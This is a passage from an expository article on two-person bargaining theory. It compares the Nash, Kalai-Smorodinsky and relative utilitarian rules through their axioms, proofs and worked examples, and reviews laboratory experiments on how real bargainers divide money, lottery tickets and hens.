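To prove this, rescale the problem so that the ideal point is (1, 1), and let (k, k) be the highest agreement at which the players get equal utilities. Draw the L-shaped set of all points in the unit square at which at least one player gets no more than k. This set contains the problem, since if both players could get more than k, they could discard some utility and reach an equal-utility point above (k, k). The L is symmetric and has the same ideal point. Equal payoffs and weak Pareto optimality require the rule to pick (k,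 k) from it, and weakened IIA then requires the same choice in the original problem.

Like Nash's proof, this one starts from a larger set that encloses the problem. It shows that the KS rule also relies on a kind of independence, so the dispute is narrower than a choice between independence and monotonicity. Among problems with the same ideal point, the KS rule ranks agreements consistently, by the smaller of the two people's gains, each measured as a fraction of that person's best possible gain. Its supporters can agree that two people should choose consistently and deny only that they should ignore the loss of someone's best outcome, which was the issue in Luce and Raiffa's games A and B.

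Nash's rule also satisfies weakened IIA, because it satisfies the full axiom. In this theorem, the requirement of equal payoffs separates it from the KS rule. From the L-shaped set, Nash's rule selects both (1, k) and (k, 1), whereas the KS rule selects only (k, k). Compared with either of Nash's selections, (k, k) is worse for one player and no better for the other.

However, monotonicity is not redundant. According to Xu and Yoshihara's survey, Conley and Wilkie proved in 1991 that the 1975 theorem still holds in this setting if monotonicity is required only between problems that have the same ideal point.

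The two rules also differ when the feasible set grows. *A New Insight into Three Bargaining Solutions in Convex Problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2004) allows lotteries again and shows that, for two players, the KS rule is the only one that is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant and that keeps its choice whenever the set grows, the ideal point stays the same and the old agreement is still on the frontier. Nash's rule violates this last condition in Kapeller and Steinerberger's pair of problems, where it moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) although (0.7, 0.7) is still on the frontier.

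### A family with both rules in it

*Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) identifies the rules that satisfy weakened IIA and several other conditions in problems where players can throw utility away but may not be able to use lotteries. Its version of the axiom applies when the players' best possible utilities are equal to each other, both before and after the cut. The other conditions are scale invariance, continuity, the weaker symmetry condition, and a form of Pareto optimality that requires at least one accepted agreement to be fully efficient.

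Every rule that meets these conditions scores an agreement by a weighted product of the players' fractions. For two players with fractions f₁ and f₂, the product is

f₁ʷ · f₂¹⁻ʷ,

where w is the weight on player 1. In the simplest cases there is one set of permitted weights, and each agreement gets the lowest score that any permitted weight gives it. If w = 1/2 is the only permitted weight, the score is the square root of the product of the fractions, and the result is Nash's rule. If every weight from 0 to 1 is permitted, the lowest score puts all the weight on the player with the smaller fraction, and the result is the KS rule.

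Other sets of weights give rules in between. In Ana and Ben's menu with the match worth 0.7 to Ben, the lake scores 0.75 whatever the weights. If the permitted weights run from 1/3 to 2/3, the match scores 0.7 to the power 2/3, or about 0.79, and the couple go to the match. If they run from 0.1 to 0.9, the match scores about 0.73 and the couple stay at the lake. They stay at the lake only if the rule can put more than about 81% of the weight on the worse-off player.

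Nakamura describes the general rule as the choice of a planner with a panel of advisers. Each adviser is averse to inequality and scores an agreement by the least favourable weights, adjusted for how reasonable the adviser finds those weights. The planner is optimistic and uses the highest score that any adviser reports. The family of rules therefore extends beyond the range between Nash's rule and the KS rule, and includes the relative utilitarian rule, which chooses the agreement with the largest sum of the players' fractions.

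### A consistency test for randomising

Peitler argues for the relative utilitarian rule, and against the other two, by considering what should happen when lotteries become available. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, so a lottery can't be better than its best outcome. An agreement that was among the best without lotteries should therefore still be among the best when they are available.

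Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between two holiday cottages, one worth (1, 0.5) and the other (0.5, 1), and can throw utility away. The possible agreements form an L-shaped set like the one in Xu and Yoshihara's proof, with k = 0.5. Allowing lotteries adds the straight line between the two points, whose midpoint is (0.75, 0.75).

| Rule | Without lotteries | With lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Either cottage | (0.75, 0.75) only |
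| KS, equal fractions | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.75) only |
| KS, largest smaller fraction | Any agreement giving one player 0.5 and the other at least 0.5 | (0.75, 0.75) only |
| Relative utilitarian | Either cottage | Either cottage, or any lottery between them |

Both rules fail the test, because neither accepts any of the same agreements once lotteries are allowed. Nash's rule accepts either cottage if the couple have no coin to flip, but rejects both if they have one.

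The test, like the defence of IIA as group choice, assumes that two people with opposed interests should choose as one rational person would. Someone who thinks the pair has no ranking of its own can reject both.

Peitler's theorem shows that only the relative utilitarian rule passes the test and also satisfies Pareto optimality, scale invariance, the weaker symmetry condition, weakened IIA and a condition on lotteries. The last requires that, when lotteries are allowed, any lottery between two accepted agreements also be acceptable.

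For two players, the proof starts from the list (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1). Pareto optimality and symmetry require the rule to select both of the last two agreements. By the consistency test, it must also select them when lotteries are allowed, and it must then select every point on the line between them. The players' utilities add up to 1 + x everywhere on that line. Any problem whose ideal point is (1, 1) fits inside the set of lotteries over such a list, with x chosen so that the problem just touches the line. Weakened IIA then makes the rule select exactly the points where the problem touches the line, which are the points with the largest sum of utilities. Rescaling extends the result to all other problems.

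### What the relative utilitarian rule does for Ben

The relative utilitarian rule passes the test but still leaves player 2 worse off in the 1975 example. Each player's best possible gain is 1 in both problems, so the rule moves from (0.75, 0.75) in S₁ to (1, 0.7) in S₂, as the utilitarian solution does, and violates individual monotonicity. It can't satisfy full IIA either, which Peitler notes is incompatible with the theorem's other conditions.

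The rule can cost Ben more than Nash's does. His payoffs on the menu of concert, lake and match, without lotteries, are:

| Value of the match to Ben | Nash | KS | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the relative utilitarian rule, the couple abandon the lake once the match is worth more than 0.5 to Ben, which can leave him almost 0.25 worse off. Allowing lotteries would not change the last column.

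A different complaint concerns indivisible goods. Suppose there is one concert ticket, and Ana and Ben each value it at 1. If lotteries are allowed, Nash's rule and the KS rule both require even odds. The relative utilitarian rule allows either a coin toss or simply giving the ticket to Ana, because the utilities sum to 1 either way. Many people think the toss is fairer, and some theorists conclude that fairness matters more here than the axioms of expected utility.

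Peitler replies that the toss appeals to us for reasons that the problem leaves out. People may care about the procedure itself, and then a public toss is a different outcome from a secret one. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, which the rule allows. Finally, it guards against a biased arbitrator, whereas the theory assumes an unbiased one. Peitler adds that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly for one party in more than 94.5% of cases.

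To separate fairness from tie-breaking, Peitler supposes that the only randomising device destroys the ticket with probability c and otherwise gives each player an even chance of it. Nash's rule and the KS rule both use the device whenever c is below 1. At c = 0.9, Ana and Ben would each have a 5% chance of the ticket, and nine times out of ten nobody would go to the concert. The relative utilitarian rule never uses the device if c is above 0. Someone who values the toss could reasonably accept a small risk of destroying the ticket but refuse a 90% risk, and none of the three rules allows for this view.

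The complaint is stronger when the players' positions are slightly unequal, because then there is no tie to break. Suppose the lake is closed, the concert is worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ana, and the match is worth 1 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben. Their payoffs sum to 1.2 at the match and 1 at the concert, so under the relative utilitarian rule the couple always go to the match, without a lottery, and Ben gets 0.2. Nash's rule gives the match a probability of 62.5%, which is worth 0.625 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben.

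*Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* compares bargaining rules with a fair coin toss whose winner gets their best payoff. Nash's rule and the KS rule always do at least as well for both players as this toss. If the loser gets nothing, the toss gives Ben an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.2 under the relative utilitarian rule. A supporter of that rule can answer only that each extra 1% chance of the concert would lower Ana's payoff by 0.01 and raise Ben's by 0.008.

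## What bargainers do in experiments

Both sides in the dispute over S₁ and S₂ make claims about how people bargain. Kalai and Smorodinsky expected player 2 to press for more in S₂, while Binmore expected player 2 to give way. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have had pairs of people bargain over small sums of real money in laboratories. Most of these experiments bear on IIA or scale invariance, and few provide much evidence about monotonicity.

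### What a fair test needs

Nash's rule and the KS rule apply to utilities, but an experimenter sees only money. If two people divide a dollar differently than a rule predicts, the rule may be wrong, or one of them may dislike risk or care about what the other earns. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, point out that a proper test requires measuring the bargainers' preferences and making sure both know the results.

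Experimenters can measure each person's utilities before the talks. Nydegger (1977), in *Independent utility scaling and the nash bargaining model*, used a new method for this to repeat an earlier experiment. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Shared information in bargaining*, discuss their 1979 experiment, which used lottery tickets instead. In such experiments, the players divide 100 tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning that person's own prize. A player either wins the prize or gets nothing, so we can set the utility of the prize at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0. Forty tickets then have a utility of 0.4 for anyone who maximises expected utility, however cautious they are with money.

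A test of individual monotonicity also needs two problems to which the axiom applies, so that one player's prospects improve while the other's best possible utility stays the same. Nash's rule must predict a loss large enough to notice. In the 1975 example, player 2 would lose only 5 tickets out of 100 under Nash's rule and gain about 2 under the KS rule, a difference that ordinary variation between pairs could easily hide. If the new corner of S₂ is (1, 0.6) instead of (1, 0.7), Nash's rule predicts a loss of 15 tickets and the KS rule predicts no change.

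### The pull of equal money

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, had 30 pairs of male undergraduates bargain face to face, with ten pairs in each of three conditions. In the second condition, player 1 could not get more than 60 cents. In the third, the players divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 2 cents each to player 1 and 1 cent each to player 2. The payoffs below are in cents, with player 1's first:

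| Condition | Nash | KS | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide a dollar | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Divide a dollar, player 1 gets at most 60 | 50, 50 | 37.5, 62.5 | 50, 50 |
| Divide 60 chips of unequal value | 60, 30 | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

Nydegger and Owen took the second result as support for IIA against Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom. The result contradicts the KS rule's prediction if the players were risk-neutral and cared only about their own money, but it is consistent with the axiom. Lifting the cap raises the most player 1 can get and leaves player 2's maximum at a dollar, so the axiom requires only that player 1 not end up worse off. Player 1 got 50 cents with and without the cap.

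The result is also weak evidence for Nash's rule. Both rules are scale invariant and predict 30 chips each, but every pair equalised money instead, giving 20 chips to player 1 and 40 to player 2 so that each earned 40 cents. People who always equalise money will also split a dollar evenly under a 60-cent cap, whether or not they accept IIA. Galeotti and colleagues call the cap a weak test for a similar reason, since the even split was both equal and as large in total as any other agreement.

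Whether players tend towards equal expected winnings depends on what they know. Suppose Ana's prize is $5 and Ben's is $15. Fifty tickets each would give them equal chances, while 75 tickets for Ana and 25 for Ben would give them equal expected winnings of $3.75. Nash's rule and the KS rule both predict 50 tickets each, whether or not the players know each other's prizes. In the 1979 experiment, pairs who knew only their own prizes divided the tickets almost evenly. When both players knew both prizes, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. The set of utility pairs was the same in both conditions, so no rule that depends only on that set can account for the difference.

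### Hens, eggs and taxes

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms one at a time with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 imaginary hens between their two farms, and could chat and exchange offers freely. The farmers then sold the hens' eggs to the experimenters for real money. The 12 versions of the problem differed in the number of eggs per hen, the taxes on each farm, and the number of hens each farmer would get without an agreement. The set-up resembles Chen and Maskin's model of bargaining over inputs.

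When the farms were identical, 90 of the 105 pairs took 75 hens each. When one farmer's hens laid two eggs instead of one, both rules still predicted 75 hens each, but only 15 pairs chose that division. Fifty-nine pairs gave 100 hens to the farmer with the less productive hens, so that both farmers earned the same. Scale invariance therefore failed, as it had with the poker chips.

To test IIA, Navarro and Veszteg taxed one farmer's earnings above a threshold at 66%. In one version, the farms were otherwise identical and the threshold was 75. The KS rule predicts that the taxed farmer gets 66 hens and the other 84, but 80 of the 87 pairs still took 75 each. In general, a tax that began above what the farmers usually agreed on had no clear effect. This fits IIA, but it also fits a preference for equal money.

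Two of the taxes affected earnings that the farmers usually reached, and Navarro and Veszteg used these to test individual monotonicity. In the clearer case, the weaker farmer had less productive hens and would get only 30 hens without an agreement, while the other farmer would get 90. A tax on the weaker farmer's earnings above 45 lowered that farmer's earnings in both Tokyo and Paris. The weaker farmer therefore had better prospects and earned more without the tax, which is consistent with the axiom. The second tax lowered the taxed farmer's earnings in Tokyo but had no detectable effect in Paris.

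Navarro and Veszteg conclude that the data support individual monotonicity. But they set each tax to begin exactly at the earnings that Nash's rule assigns to the taxed farmer, so the rule predicts the same agreement with or without the tax. The rule therefore satisfies the axiom in these problems, as it does in Luce and Raiffa's games A and B. The experiment could have revealed people who do better when taxed, but not the loss that Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to.

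Neither rule predicted the agreements well. Nash's rule matched 28% of them and the KS rule 13%, while an equal division of the money matched 46%. The "deal-me-out" rule's predictions came closest on average. This rule divides the money equally unless that would leave one player with less than they would get by walking away, in which case that player gets the walk-away amount and the other gets the rest. A second experiment with 84 participants, which replaced the hens with tokens, gave similar results.

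Some stronger farmers accepted an equal division in versions of the experiment where it gave them less than their disagreement payoff. The theories assume that nobody does this. When equality cost the stronger farmer 17% of the disagreement payoff, 32% of agreements were equal. That share fell to about 19% at a cost of 44%, and to zero at 62%.

Dividing money gains equally is Kalai's egalitarian solution with people's gains compared in money. That solution satisfies IIA and individual monotonicity but violates scale invariance, which is the pattern Navarro and Veszteg found. The participants seem to have compared gains between people, which Nash's axioms rule out, at least when their screens showed the comparison.

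### Choosing from a short menu

An equal division is less attractive when it makes the total smaller. Galeotti and colleagues gave 112 participants in Norwich 22 menus of two or three contracts, each of which specified an amount for each person. Pairs had two minutes to chat and agree on a contract, and earned nothing if they failed. Six of the menus contained the contracts (40, 120) and (120, 40) and one equal contract. The payoffs are in points, worth 5 pence each:

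| Equal contract | Pairs choosing it | Pairs choosing an unequal contract | Average points per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 30) | 7% | 80% | 66.4 |
| (40, 40) | 4% | 85% | 69.8 |
| (50, 50) | 46% | 43% | 57.5 |
| (60, 60) | 79% | 13% | 57.1 |
| (70, 70) | 83% | 17% | 71.7 |
| (80, 80) | 95% | 4% | 78.5 |

If people care only about their own money and do not mind risk, Nash's rule predicts an unequal contract until the equal one is worth about 69 to each person, and the equal contract after that. The KS rule predicts the equal contract whenever it is worth more than 40. Bargainers actually shifted to the equal contract gradually as its value rose, as one would expect if people differ in how much they value equality.

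Individual monotonicity applies to these menus, although Galeotti and colleagues did not present them as a test of it. Raising the equal contract from (40, 40) to (60, 60) improves it for both players, makes no other contract worse, and leaves each player's best possible payoff at 120. Yet the average payoff fell by almost 13 points, because pairs who would otherwise have chosen an unequal contract worth 160 in total chose the equal one worth 120.

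This is a loss only in average earnings. Someone who would have ended up with 40 gained from the change, and someone who dislikes inequality may prefer 60 each to a chance at 120. The fall also does not support Nash's rule over the KS rule. Many pairs used the chat to play rock-paper-scissors for the better side of an unequal contract, and the losers almost always kept their word. If we count this game as a lottery, it is worth 80 to each player, so both rules predict an average of 80 whatever the equal contract is worth.

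Galeotti and colleagues also removed (120, 40) from the menus. With it, 46% of pairs chose (50, 50), and without it, 32% did. Over all the menus, the equal contract's share was 39.6% when there were two unequal contracts and 35.0% when there was one (p = 0.05). Under IIA, removing an option should not make the equal contract less popular. The KS rule predicts a change in this direction, because (40, 120) gives player 1 only a third of their best possible payoff when (120, 40) is available, but 80% when it is removed and their best payoff falls to 50.

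The violation is small, but no preferences can reconcile it with Nash's rule, as long as the value of a contract to a person does not depend on what else is on the menu. Most of the other results are easier to reconcile with the rules. In the menus with (50, 50) and two unequal contracts, 71% chose equality when the favoured player's payoff was 70, which is consistent with Nash's rule if at least 46% of people dislike inequality. When that payoff was 240, 51% chose an unequal contract, which is consistent with the KS rule if at least 29% of people care about the total. So an experimenter who does not measure preferences can defend either rule by assuming suitable ones.

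Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, studied the effect of adding a contract to a menu in an experiment with 272 participants. One menu offered (40, 120) and (65, 55). When they added (120, 40), player 1's favourite, the share of pairs choosing (65, 55) rose from 75% to 87.5%, although few pairs chose the new contract. Player 2's average payoff fell from about 62 points to 55. Strong monotonicity forbids this loss, but individual monotonicity does not, because player 1's best possible payoff had risen. The KS rule predicts a switch from (40, 120) to (65, 55) and Nash's rule does not, though most pairs had chosen (65, 55) even before the addition.

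Adding contracts had no significant effect when the menu already contained an equal one. Given a choice between (40, 120) and (60, 60), 92% of pairs chose (60, 60), although both rules predict (40, 120) for players who care only about money. The same menu had produced only 64% equal agreements in the 2018 experiment. Because results can differ this much between groups, comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than any single percentage.

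Banerjee (2020), in *Effect of reduced opportunities on bargaining outcomes*, tested whether the effect of ruling out some possible divisions depends on the bargainers' status. The 130 participants in India negotiated by text over how to share a sum, and some of them could see each other's rank on a test. In some pairs, Banerjee ruled out divisions in a way that favoured one player. Without ranks, the favoured players did not do significantly better than the control group (p = 0.30). With ranks, the restriction may have made a difference (p = 0.06). Banerjee concludes that IIA holds only when the bargainers are in symmetric positions, but the simple comparison gives only weak evidence for this. Maus (2024), in *Essays on Social Reference Points and the Compromise Effect in Bargaining*, reports experiments on social comparisons and on the tendency to choose middle options.

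### The missing experiment

None of the experiments with hens, chips or menus compared S₁ with S₂, or any other pair of problems in which one player's prospects improve but Nash's rule gives that player less, so they don't show whether Kalai and Smorodinsky or Binmore was right about player 2.

Running the 1975 pair with equal prizes would not settle the matter either. The KS rule gives the players equal utilities in both problems, so if the prizes are equal it also gives them equal expected money, and an experimenter could not tell the rule from the norm. Unequal prizes would separate them. Suppose the players bargain for chances of winning, and that player 1's prize is $20 and player 2's is $10. The first problem is S₁, and the second adds the agreement (1, 0.6) and the lotteries it makes possible. The predicted chances of winning are:

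| | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 75%, 75% | 100%, 60% |
| KS | 75%, 75% | 75%, 75% |
| Equal expected money | 43%, 86% | 43%, 86% |

The 1979 results suggest that players who know only their own prizes will be less drawn to splits that equalize money. The experimenter could then run the problems both ways and see whether player 2's chance of winning falls when the options improve.

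Even this experiment would not be a perfect test of Binmore's argument, because the argument concerns players who exploit their positions fully. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) describe people's failure to do this in laboratories as a recurring puzzle. When two people divide a fixed sum, for example, both rules predict that a player whose walk-away payoff rises by a dollar will get 50 cents more. According to Navarro and Veszteg, the increase was around 35 cents in earlier experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich. If player 2 held out for 75% in the second problem, Binmore could reply that the players had not yet learned how strong player 1's position was.

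### What an arbitrator can learn from this

These results count against Nash's rule and the KS rule as predictions, since both rules satisfy scale invariance and people who can see each other's money regularly violate it. They don't count in the same way against using either rule in arbitration, because an award can be fair even if the parties would not have reached it themselves. The fact that students split a dollar evenly does not show that an even split is just, nor does the stronger farmers' behavior show that it is right to accept less than one could get by walking away.

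An arbitrator can learn from bargainers' behaviour which awards people are likely to resist. In 64% of the pairs who failed to agree in Navarro and Veszteg's experiment, the farmer with the worse walk-away payoff refused to earn less than the other, even though refusing cost them money. If the parties are free to reject an award, an arbitrator who follows either rule may meet the same refusal. But an arbitrator cannot apply the norm of equal money when there are no sums to compare, as when parents disagree about where a child should live.

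Experiments could also ask people directly which principles they accept. Navarro and Veszteg quote Thomson's belief, from casual observation, that the monotonicity axioms are "readily understood and endorsed by the man on the street". But people might endorse monotonicity as a principle and still give way when bargaining over S₂.

The incentive argument is easier to test, because it is a claim about what people will do under a given rule. A computer could divide the tickets by Nash's rule in some sessions and by the KS rule in others, and let player 2 choose beforehand whether to make the (1, 0.6) agreement available. Under Nash's rule, player 2 does better by withholding it. If most people in that position withheld it for that reason, an arbitrator would have a practical reason to avoid Nash's rule, whatever people do when they bargain freely.
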